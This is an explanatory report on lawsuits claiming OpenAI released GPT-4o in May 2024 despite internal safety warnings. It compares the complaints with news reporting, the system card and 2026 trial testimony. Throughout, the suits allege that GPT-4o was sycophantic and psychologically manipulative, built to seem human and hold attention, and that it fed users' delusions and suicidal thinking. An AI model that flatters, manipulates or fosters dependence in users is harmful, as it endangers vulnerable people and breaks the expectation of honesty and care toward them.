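# The allegation that OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal safety warnings

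## GPT-4o, the lawsuits and the claim they share

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue and answer what people write. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, launched it on 13 May 2024. The model handles images and audio as well as text, and it was ChatGPT's default until August 2025. OpenAI has since withdrawn it.

Since August 2025, families, individual users and nine US states have sued OpenAI over harm they trace to ChatGPT. Many of the private suits concern GPT-4o. Some of the people in these cases died by suicide, while others survived and describe delusions, breakdowns or a dependence on the chatbot. The plaintiffs' lawyers give the same account across these cases. They say OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out in the spring of 2024, over the objections of its own safety staff, and built it to feel like a companion.

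### One name, many versions

OpenAI changed GPT-4o many times without renaming it. These changes come largely from post-training, the stage after a model's initial training in which human ratings and other feedback shape how it responds. Another round of post-training can make a model warmer, wordier or more willing to discuss a subject.

Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Michael Lines, a Californian who used the model heavily, gives a partial history of these updates. In its release notes, OpenAI described the model's writing after a November 2024 update as "more natural, audience-aware, and tailored". A January 2025 update increased the model's use of emoji, and more updates followed through the first half of that year. Lines's lawyers interpret the updates as an effort to make the product seem more human and keep people using it longer, but a release note about better writing is also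 consistent with more ordinary explanations.

The versions matter because the suits' shared claim is about GPT-4o's launch, while the harm came later. Adam Raine, the teenager in the first suit, used ChatGPT regularly from September 2024 until his death in April 2025, according to the *First Amended Complaint* by his parents' lawyers, Edelson PC. By then OpenAI had updated the model more than once. A hurried test in May 2024 helps explain what happened to him only if the fault was present at launch, or if a longer test would have led OpenAI to build the later versions differently.

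### The suits in order of filing

Most of the private plaintiffs have sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, along with the company. The main suits are these:

- 26 August 2025: Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco Superior Court over the suicide of their son Adam, aged 16, as recorded in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).
- 6 November 2025: Two groups, the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law) and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven suits in California, which Tech Justice Law Project (2025) listed in a press release.
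  - The parents of Zane Shamblin, 23, of Texas, sued in Los Angeles over his suicide.
  - Jennifer Fox sued in Los Angeles over the suicide of Joe Ceccanti, 48, of Oregon.
  - Cedric Lacey sued in San Francisco over the suicide of Amaurie Lacey, 17, of Georgia.
  - Karen Enneking sued in San Francisco over the suicide of Joshua Enneking, 26, of Florida.
  - Jacob Irwin, 30, of Wisconsin, sued in San Francisco on his own behalf.
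  - Hannah Madden, 32, of North Carolina, and Allan Brooks, 48, of Ontario, each sued in Los Angeles, also on their own behalf.
- 11 December 2025: The estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, of Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT deepened her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- 3 February 2026: A San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits. They were the nine above and three newer ones, *DeCruise* from San Diego, *Jacquez* from Alameda and *Gray* from Los Angeles.
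- 9 April 2026: An anonymous woman sued in California, alleging that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to people she knew; the case appears in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).
- 6 May 2026: Paul Hebert, founder of a group called the AI Recovery Collective, sued in San Francisco over psychological harm that he dates to 2025, Tech Observer reported.
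- 1 June 2026: Florida's attorney general sued in the state circuit court for Highlands County, chiefly under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.
- 11 June 2026: Kristie Carrier sued in San Francisco over the death of her daughter Alice, 24, who had confided in GPT-4o about wanting to end her life, according to Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*.
- 1 July 2026: Michael Lines, 34, who survived a suicide attempt, sued in San Francisco and alleges that GPT-4o fed his religious delusions.
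- 14 October 2026: Eight states sued separately, each in one of its own courts: Arizona (Maricopa County), Arkansas (Faulkner), Idaho (Ada), Iowa (Polk), Kansas (Shawnee), Montana (Lewis and Clark), Nebraska (Buffalo) and West Virginia (Mason).
- 14 October 2026: Four more private suits reached San Francisco Superior Court.
  - The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued over his suicide.
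  - Mariah Hill and Garrett Works each allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT brought on psychosis.
  - James Gates brought the fourth suit, also alleging harm from OpenAI's products.
- 27 October 2026: The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued in California, alleging that ChatGPT helped their daughter to stop the medication that controlled it. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) carries the reminder that no court has tested this.

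*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) is the source for the 14 October entries. It also counts a proposed federal class action of 13 October, which concerns OpenAI's collection of children's data and has little to do with the launch of GPT-4o.

Coordination is a Californian procedure that puts similar cases from different counties before one judge, so that the parties do not repeat the same motions and document requests. According to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the lawyers for the seven November plaintiffs asked for coordination and OpenAI supported them. The Raines and First County Bank, which is suing for the Adams estate, opposed it. The result was Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), an unsigned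 article on a local news site, reports that the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026.

In their petition, the November plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that all the cases involved the same product "(and even version)". All the cases involve ChatGPT, but whether they involve the same version depends on when each person used it, and the claim is harder to support for the newer cases. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects the Habib case to join the coordinated proceeding, which it describes as dealing with GPT-4o's design and deployment, but a rushed launch in 2024 is at best a distant cause of Mathias Habib's death in April 2026. His father blames a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months, and by Focal News' account of the lawsuit, the boy began to express suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, more than half a year after GPT-4o had stopped being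 ChatGPT's default.

### The shared claim, and what a complaint is worth

The best-known wording of the claim comes from the November 2025 press release, in which the two groups wrote that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, "despite internal warnings that the product was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, added that the product "was designed to blur the line between tool and companion", and that the purpose was engagement and market share.

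Bergman's phrase is a lawyer's summary for the press and does not come from an OpenAI document. The lawyers also wrote the sentence about internal warnings. Fortune (2025) carried an Associated Press report the next day that attributed the claim to the lawsuits in almost the same words. Newspapers that repeated the claim probably relied on the same press release.

The complaints need the same care because they are not evidence. A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit. In it, the plaintiff alleges what happened and which laws the defendant broke, and asks the court for a remedy. The lawyer who signs it vouches that its factual claims have support, or are likely to find support once the plaintiff can investigate, which is a real but light duty. The defendant then replies. At an early stage, a judge may consider whether the allegations would amount to a valid legal claim, assuming for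 that purpose that they are true. A plaintiff who gets past this stage has not yet proved anything. Proof comes later, from discovery (in which each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath) and from trial.

The Raines plead from personal knowledge about themselves and "upon information and belief as to all other matters", the standard wording for things a plaintiff believes based on other people's information. They can quote their son's conversations with ChatGPT, but they did not witness OpenAI's decision on when to launch. Their complaint lists as defendants ten "John Doe" employees who allegedly took part in or approved cutting the tests short, overriding advice to delay the launch, or putting engaging features ahead of suicide prevention. The parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, state that they do not yet know who these people are. Ten more unnamed defendants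 are investors who allegedly pressed for speed.

Florida's lawyers are in a similar position. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), they claim personal knowledge only of what OpenAI and Altman said in public. For events inside the company, they cite newspapers, magazines, podcasts and court testimony from other cases. For example, they and Lines's lawyers both use the same remark from an unnamed employee, who said that OpenAI had arranged the party for the launch "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Florida's footnote for the remark cites a July 2024 article in the online magazine Futurism.

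The filings share a good deal of text. The Raines' list of the features that supposedly fostered dependence appears word for word in the November plaintiffs' petition for coordination. Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the eight states' suits, which share the same counsel. This isn't improper, since lawyers with similar cases routinely borrow from one another. But it makes the number of suits weak evidence for their account of the launch. The strength of that account depends on the underlying sources, which are far fewer than the suits.

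On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post listing safeguards it hoped to improve. "Our top priority is making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse," the company wrote, as quoted by Bloomberg Government. It did not immediately answer questions from the Associated Press (2026) about Florida's suit. Focal News reports that OpenAI has argued in court that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside product liability law.

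### Five propositions

The claim sounds like a single accusation, but it contains at least five, and they need different kinds of proof.

1. OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google. Florida's lawyers give the most definite version: OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google would release an updated model that spring, and brought GPT-4o forward to the day before.

2. OpenAI cut the safety testing short. The plaintiffs say that the company squeezed months of work into a single week. Three terms come up constantly here. Red teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, in order to find its faults. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's written procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks before release. A system card is the report in which a developer describes a model's safety tests and known risks. Florida's lawyers rely on the Preparedness Framework,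 and this raises a difficulty that they do not address, since a procedure for catastrophic risks might have run for months without anyone checking whether the model flattered lonely people.

3. Safety staff objected, and management overruled them. The lawyers for the Raines, for Florida and for Lines all allege that Altman did the overruling personally. The Raines' lawyers add that the unnamed employees had a part in overriding advice to delay. The November press release mentions resignations in protest and does not mention anyone being overruled.

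4. The staff had warned of sycophancy and psychological manipulation. This is the most specific of the five and, so far, the one with the least behind it. In the passages where Florida's lawyers describe the launch, staff want more time to find out how the system could fail or hurt people, and former employees complain that products came before safety. Nobody in those passages warns about flattery. The complaint for Lines is similar: the lawyers say that OpenAI knew the product was dangerous, then quote a departing researcher on the decline of "safety culture and processes". Someone may well have given the more specific warning inside the company. If so, it should be in emails or test records that discovery can reach.

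5. OpenAI built the product to seem human and to hold people's attention. The Raines' lawyers point to a memory that stores personal details, expressions of empathy, sycophancy, a habit of prolonging conversations, and round-the-clock availability. They add a change in the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI publishes how its models should behave, first issued on 8 May 2024. In their account the company replaced a flat refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and did so for the sake of engagement.

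Any of these propositions could be true without the others. If OpenAI rushed the tests to beat Google while its staff worried only about weapons and cyberattacks, the first three would be true and the fourth false. If OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering through updates in 2025, that would support the fifth without implicating the launch. The word "knowingly" in the press release depends on the fourth, because the lawyers allege that OpenAI knew of this particular danger, and a company can be careless about testing without knowing that.

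Not every plaintiff needs all five. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded promises of safety, especially to parents. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as signs that the company intended to manipulate users. They also allege inadequate testing across successive releases, so their cases could succeed even if the allegations about one week in May 2024 were disproved. The private plaintiffs' cases depend more on that week. The events of that week are also the easiest part of the claim to check, because a launch date and a testing schedule leave records.

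## How the launch was scheduled and the safety tests compressed

OpenAI presented GPT-4o in a live webcast on Monday 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, hosted the webcast. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that week that GPT-4o was only slightly more sophisticated than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, though much faster and cheaper to use.

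OpenAI chose GPT-4o's launch date because of Google, according to *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, a Fortune article by Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024). Their sources said OpenAI knew that Google would show new AI features on 14 May and tease a model with abilities like GPT-4o's. They said OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from Google and head off talk that its rival was pulling ahead. OpenAI denied this and told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

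The denial is hard to reconcile with the account of a member of OpenAI's safety staff, who told the Washington Post that the company set a launch date before it had a finished model to test.

### Preparing for a fixed date

The Post published its report in July 2024, and the Sun Journal in Maine reprinted it in full. The most detailed account comes from an anonymous representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which runs the tests under the Preparedness Framework. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply the framework. The tests cover catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as incidents that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or severely harm or kill many people. No law required the tests, and OpenAI's 2023 promise to the White House to test new models before release was voluntary.

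In April the representative realised that time for testing would be tight. He and company leaders, including Murati, agreed on a "fallback plan". If tests of the final version revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs to have "all systems go the moment we have the model". It booked human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. The group, then a new panel, receives a scorecard of a model's risks and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether to change anything.

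Before the tests began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. The team then ran the tests in a single week.

The team was rehearsing its tests a few weeks before the launch and had not yet received the model, so someone had chosen the launch date without seeing the test results. The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, conclude that the launch date dictated the testing timeline "not the other way around". The representative's account supports that conclusion but does not explain why OpenAI's leaders wanted that date. The evidence that competition with Google was the motive consists of Fortune's anonymous sources and the timing of the launch.

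The fallback plan is the strongest fact in OpenAI's favour, and Edelson PC leave it out of their account of the launch. It makes the party invitation look less reckless, because OpenAI could expect to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o on 13 May if the tests went badly. But the Post did not report how thoroughly the team had tested that version, so it is unclear how much safer the plan made the launch. The plan also depended on testers noticing a problem within the week, so it offered no protection against a fault that nobody was looking for.

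### Who described the test week

The Post's main claim, that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new tests, comes from three people "familiar with the matter" who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. One of them made the remark about the launch party that both Florida's lawyers and Michael Lines's lawyers use, and added, "We basically failed at the process." The Post does not give that person's job. Edelson PC call the speaker an OpenAI employee, which is likely because the speaker said "we".

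Unlike these three, the preparedness representative was defending his own team's work. He told the Post that one week was enough to complete the tests, though he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]," he said. But he also said that the process had been intense, that the team had concluded afterwards "Let's not do it again," and that it was rethinking its whole approach.

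OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", said Lindsey Held, a company spokeswoman, "though we recognize the launch was stressful for our teams". She said the company had tested the model extensively, internally and externally, and would allow more time in future.

Fortune's account is harsher. Kahn and colleagues interviewed an unspecified number of current and former employees and people familiar with the company, who all wanted anonymity because they had signed nondisclosure clauses. One source called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards". Another, who knew about the rollout, said the teams had nine days for their safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish in time.

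That second source also said that safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time, and that she told them the timing could not change. On earlier launches she had sometimes sided with them against the commercial teams and delayed a release. Her refusal is the closest the published reporting comes to describing an executive overruling safety staff on GPT-4o, and the article attributes it to one unnamed person.

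The Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of this timeline. Fortune wrote that it had independently confirmed parts of the timeline with multiple sources, but did not specify which parts. This confirmation adds some weight, but the Post, the Journal and Fortune may have spoken to some of the same people.

The Post's one week and Fortune's nine days could be the same period. Neither article gives dates, but five working days plus the weekends on either side make nine days, and people working 20-hour days probably worked weekends too.

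A more serious disagreement is over whether the team finished the tests. The representative said the week was enough to complete them. Fortune's source said the testing was not entirely concluded or verified by launch day, although the safety team had preliminarily assessed the model as safe to release. They could both be right if the team ran every test but had no time to check the results. A later dispute inside the company over the model's score for persuasion suggests that some checking happened after the launch. OpenAI told Fortune that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process".

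The complaints that reached the Post were about the testing process. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI had announced its new testing procedure with some pride and then treated it as an afterthought. Their complaints support the charge that the company rushed its tests over staff objections, but they are little evidence that staff had told management this model was dangerous.

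### Testing before and after that week

Some of the safety work on GPT-4o took place before and after early May. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes external red teaming that ran from early March to late June 2024. More than 100 people from 29 countries took part, and between them they spoke 45 languages. They tested successive snapshots of the model in four phases, using an internal tool at first and the iPhone app in the last phase.

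By launch day, outside red teamers had been testing versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks. The plaintiffs' lawyers write that OpenAI squeezed its safety evaluation into a week, but that describes only the preparedness tests of the final version. The timeline also reflects poorly on OpenAI, because red teaming continued for about six weeks after the model's public release.

Some of that later work may have concerned the voice feature, which OpenAI had demonstrated in May but not yet released. Held told the Post that the company had delayed some multimedia features "initially to continue our safety work". The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that safety tests had pushed voice back to the autumn. It treated the delay as another sign of haste, but the delay is at least as good a sign that OpenAI would postpone part of a product when testing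 was unfinished.

In a safety update after the launch, OpenAI put the number of outside experts at more than 70. The larger figure in the system card may include people who joined later or reflect a different way of counting. The update also restated OpenAI's rule that it would not release a model that scored above "Medium" risk in the preparedness tests until it had added enough safeguards to bring the score back down.

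### What the Raine complaint adds

Paragraphs 96 to 99 of the amended Raine complaint cover the same weeks. Much of their wording comes from the Post's report, but several claims go beyond both that report and Fortune's.

| Point | Edelson PC, for the Raines | Washington Post, in the Sun Journal | Fortune, by Kahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launch date | Altman moved it up from later in 2024 after learning of Google's event | OpenAI's leaders set a date in May | OpenAI chose the day before Google's event |
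| Time for the tests | One week, in place of months of planned evaluation | One week | Nine days |
| Which tests | Safety evaluation in general, and red teaming | Catastrophic-risk tests | Safety assessments in general |
| Who refused more time | Altman, personally | No name given | Murati |
| Expected or early result | No mention | Staff expected a pass | Preliminary finding that the model was safe to launch |

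Edelson PC attribute the claim about months of planned evaluation to "reports" but do not name them. The Post and Fortune both support the short test period, but neither mentions a longer schedule that OpenAI abandoned or an earlier plan to launch later in the year. The claims of a longer schedule and a later launch depend on each other, because a launch planned for the autumn would have left months for testing. An internal roadmap would confirm or refute both.

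The lawyers may have taken the "months" from a Financial Times report published in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued. The report contrasted the several months that testers used to get with the days they got later. But it was about OpenAI's testing of newer models, which it compared with the testing of GPT-4. A long test of GPT-4 does not show that OpenAI had planned a long test of GPT-4o.

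The complaint cites no source for its claim that Altman "personally overruled" the safety staff. According to Fortune, the staff took their request to Murati, and she refused it. Altman may still have been behind the refusal, since Murati worked under him and may have been passing on his decision when she said the date could not change. The Post's phrase "OpenAI's leaders" fits that reading, but it also fits a joint decision by several executives.

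Fortune reported something close to the lawyers' version, but about a different model. According to Kahn and colleagues, Altman insisted on quickly releasing o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI launched in September 2024. Many of Murati's teams were convinced that it was not ready, but the company overruled them. The lawyers may have applied this account to the GPT-4o launch that spring, or they may have an undisclosed source for their version.

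In the Florida Attorney General's complaint, the state's lawyers allege that Altman "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment of ChatGPT" and personally chose which features went into production. These general claims about how he ran the company do not identify a request for more time that he turned down. The lawyers also cite a long New Yorker investigation of Altman from April 2026, but it came out after the amended Raine complaint, so it cannot be the source of Edelson PC's claim.

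The Raines' lawyers also strengthen some of the wording they borrow. They write that multiple employees reported being "dismayed" at the treatment of their "vaunted new preparedness protocol", which makes both quoted phrases look like the employees' words when the Post's reporters wrote them. The lawyers also say the preparedness team admitted that the process was "squeezed". The Post attributed this to a single representative, and the lawyers omit his statement that the week was sufficient.

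They also allege that OpenAI bypassed its established testing protocols, noting that the framework required post-PhD professionals and third-party auditors for high-risk systems. According to the Post, that requirement applied only if the risks were high enough. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium", so the requirement may not have applied. The Post also does not report any minimum test period in the framework, so OpenAI could have followed it and still rushed the tests. The reporting supports the claim that OpenAI rushed its testing better than the claim that it bypassed its protocols.

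### Testimony in 2026

In May 2026, Murati gave evidence under oath in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI over its move away from nonprofit status. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes her video deposition, which lawyers played at the trial. Murati testified that Altman had once told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviews models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

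The model in that story was GPT-4 Turbo, not GPT-4o, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, a reposted news article that credits The New Yorker. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified at the same trial that OpenAI had come to put products first. Her example, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), was Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it.

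If Murati is right, Altman once tried to get a model past a safety review by misstating what the lawyers had said. That makes the Raines' allegation easier to believe, but it isn't evidence of what he did in the spring of 2024, and neither witness's example concerns the GPT-4o schedule.

### Earlier and later models

An April 2025 Financial Times report has become the usual point of comparison for GPT-4o's test week. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarized the report as describing a cut in testing time from months to days. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the Financial Times had spoken to eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers. They said that OpenAI had allowed six months to review GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and now allowed "just days" for new models.

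City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week for safety tests, which one current tester called "reckless". The model awaiting release at the time was o3, a successor to o1. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers also complained of limited resources and less thorough work.

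METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publicly made a similar complaint. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, which paraphrases METR's blog post, reports that METR had "relatively little time" with o3 and less than it got for o1.

OpenAI disputed that it had compromised on safety. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, TechBriefly reported. OpenAI also pointed to automated tests, which it said would let it do the same work in less time. That is a reasonable answer for tests a computer can run and score by itself, but less convincing for those that need people to spend weeks exploring how a model behaves without a prewritten test.

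The six-month figure for GPT-4 and the one-week figure for GPT-4o measure different things. The first is the time testers had to review GPT-4, before the Preparedness Framework existed, while the second covers only one set of tests on the final version of GPT-4o. The ten weeks of outside red teaming before GPT-4o's launch may be a fairer comparison, though that is still less than half the time GPT-4 got. OpenAI probably tested GPT-4o for less time than GPT-4, but by a much smaller factor than "six months to one week" implies.

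The later models make it harder to treat May 2024 as an exception. Held had promised more time for the process after GPT-4o. According to Fortune, Altman pushed to release o1 four months after GPT-4o's launch, almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it, and staff were still refining the model after it went on sale. The reported motive was to impress investors, and there was no Google event to beat. To the plaintiffs, this looks like a habit of putting launches first. It also weakens the claim that Google's conference alone explains GPT-4o's schedule.

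In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee and removed Altman from it, Fortune (2024) reported. The committee, which until then could only make recommendations, gained the power to oversee safety evaluations and delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and a fellow member, the former National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone, defended the o1 release in a statement to Fortune, saying it had demonstrated "rigorous evaluations". About seven months after the committee gained its new power, testers told the Financial Times that they were getting only days to run their tests.

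## The resignations and testimony cited as internal warnings

Most of the people who described GPT-4o's test week to reporters did so anonymously. To show that OpenAI's own experts had warned the company, the plaintiffs' lawyers cite people who spoke under their own names. Edelson PC's amended Raine complaint cites Jan Leike, Ilya Sutskever, William Saunders and Helen Toner. Michael Lines's lawyers, who filed after Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI had gone to trial, also cite Leike, Sutskever and Toner, and add Natasha McCauley, Mira Murati and Rosie Campbell.

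Because these people have names, it is possible to check when each of them was at OpenAI and which product they were talking about.

| Person | Position at OpenAI | Left | Origin of the remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of the Superalignment team | May 2024 | Posts on X when he resigned |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | May 2024 | Testimony, May 2026 |
| William Saunders | Research engineer | Reportedly February 2024 | Public remarks after the launch |
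| Helen Toner | Board member | November 2023 | Public remarks, then video testimony, May 2026 |
| Natasha McCauley | Board member | November 2023 | Video testimony, May 2026 |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | September 2024 | Video testimony, May 2026 |
| Rosie Campbell | Member of the AGI Readiness team | Around the end of 2024 | Testimony, May 2026 |

### What Leike objected to

Leike and Sutskever led Superalignment, a team OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. Leike's departure became public in the week of the GPT-4o launch, and he explained it on X on 17 May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes the main passages. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some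 time", until they reached "a breaking point", and that over the past years safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike may well have had GPT-4o in mind, as it was OpenAI's most prominent product that week. But he was describing a dispute that had gone on for years, and his concrete example was about research. He wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", in a passage that Edelson PC quotes. Compute is the processing power that researchers need to train and study models, and OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured at the time of the promise.

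The New Yorker investigation of April 2026, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, gave figures for the shortfall in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it actually got 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point and said the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

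If those figures are right, OpenAI broke a large public promise to its safety researchers, and Leike's general charge about priorities is easy to believe. The connection to GPT-4o is much weaker. Alignment research includes sycophancy, because a model that learns from human ratings can learn to please its raters, and a team with more compute might have done useful work on that. But the team's job was to prepare for future systems, and neither Goldman and Kahn nor the two sets of lawyers quote any remarks from Leike about how ChatGPT treated its users.

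Lines's lawyers also get the timing of Leike's warning wrong. They write that when OpenAI's "top safety researchers" warned about safety culture, Altman replied, "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." They say OpenAI then failed to follow through, and that Altman overruled his safety team and rushed GPT-4o to market. But Leike posted his explanation four days after GPT-4o's release, so OpenAI could not have disregarded it when deciding to launch. The quoted warning also came from one researcher, not several.

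Leike's earlier objections inside the company might repair the argument. He said he had been raising them for some time, and any email from spring 2024 that mentioned GPT-4o would be much better evidence than his public farewell.

### Whether the launch caused the departures

Edelson PC writes that the rushed launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of OpenAI's top safety researchers. Lines's lawyers make the same claim without the word "immediate". Both accounts begin with Sutskever, who announced his departure the day after the launch.

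Only the date connects Sutskever's exit to GPT-4o. He had helped remove Altman in November 2023, then expressed regret and voted to bring Altman back. After that, Goldman and Kahn wrote, he "seemed to disappear", and many people wondered whether OpenAI had forced him out. In his parting post he said he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) that was "both safe and beneficial".

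That doesn't sound like a protest, though Sutskever had reasons to be polite. He kept a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Lines's lawyers try to strengthen the link by adding that Altman had "infuriated" Sutskever by rushing launches. They cite a Bloomberg article from 19 November 2023, two days after the board fired Altman and almost six months before GPT-4o came out. The launches that had angered Sutskever by then therefore did not include GPT-4o.

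Saunders's evidence has a timing problem too. Edelson PC write that "after the rushed launch" he revealed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He may have spoken after the launch, but he reportedly left OpenAI about three months before it. He could describe how the company had prepared earlier releases, but he was not there for the week in which the preparedness team tested GPT-4o. A reader of the complaint could easily assume that he was still at the company then.

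Many safety staff left OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported in October that by August, around half of the company's safety-focused employees had left within a few months. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted "a handful" of safety staff who followed Sutskever and Leike out. The launch may have contributed to some of the departures, since Kahn and colleagues reported that relentless pressure to ship products, including GPT-4o, was straining the research and safety teams.

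But OpenAI was also closing the teams that these people worked in. It dissolved Superalignment the week Leike resigned and folded the work into its wider research. In October, Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, said that OpenAI was disbanding it and spreading its staff among other teams. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Campbell, who was on that team, testified that OpenAI offered its members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. Her reason for leaving had no evident connection with the GPT-4o launch seven months earlier.

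An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" disputes what people tend to infer from these closures. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that alignment remained one of the company's largest research programmes and that teams usually dissolve because of "people" more than "functions".

The departures were real, but the claim that GPT-4o "triggered" them is the lawyers' inference. It could be true of someone neither complaint names. Sutskever, Leike and Saunders had already begun or completed their break with OpenAI's leadership by the time of GPT-4o.

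Asked about the resignations at the TED2025 conference on 11 April 2025, Altman said that people held "clearly different views about AI safety systems" and pointed to OpenAI's track record. He said the company learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Edelson PC note that Adam Raine died the same day. Altman was defending the release of products before all their faults are known, which is different from ignoring a fault that staff have already reported.

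### Testimony about Altman's candour

The trial of Musk's suit in Oakland in spring 2026 produced sworn evidence about Altman's honesty, and Lines's lawyers use much of it.

Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering proof for the board of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". He confirmed that this included "undermining and pitting executives against one another". In an earlier deposition, he had said that his document ran to 52 pages. According to Reuters, he gathered the evidence before voting to remove Altman in November 2023, so it predates GPT-4o's launch by half a year.

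Murati told the court that Altman was "creating chaos" and sometimes deceived her and others. She was concerned that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she went on to say she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification for removing him. Lines's lawyers quote her criticism of Altman but leave out this testimony.

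*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* adds a detail to Murati's claim that Altman misled her about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. She compared what he had told her with the account of Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, and found what she called a "misalignment" between the two men.

Toner described the same episode from the perspective of OpenAI's directors. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, she testified that GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023 without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI had set up with Microsoft. She said Altman told the directors that the model didn't need the review, and that he did not give them "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. She thought the safety board's procedures had become "less slapdash" during her time as a director, but she still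 worried about the safety board's "fragility" when she gave her deposition.

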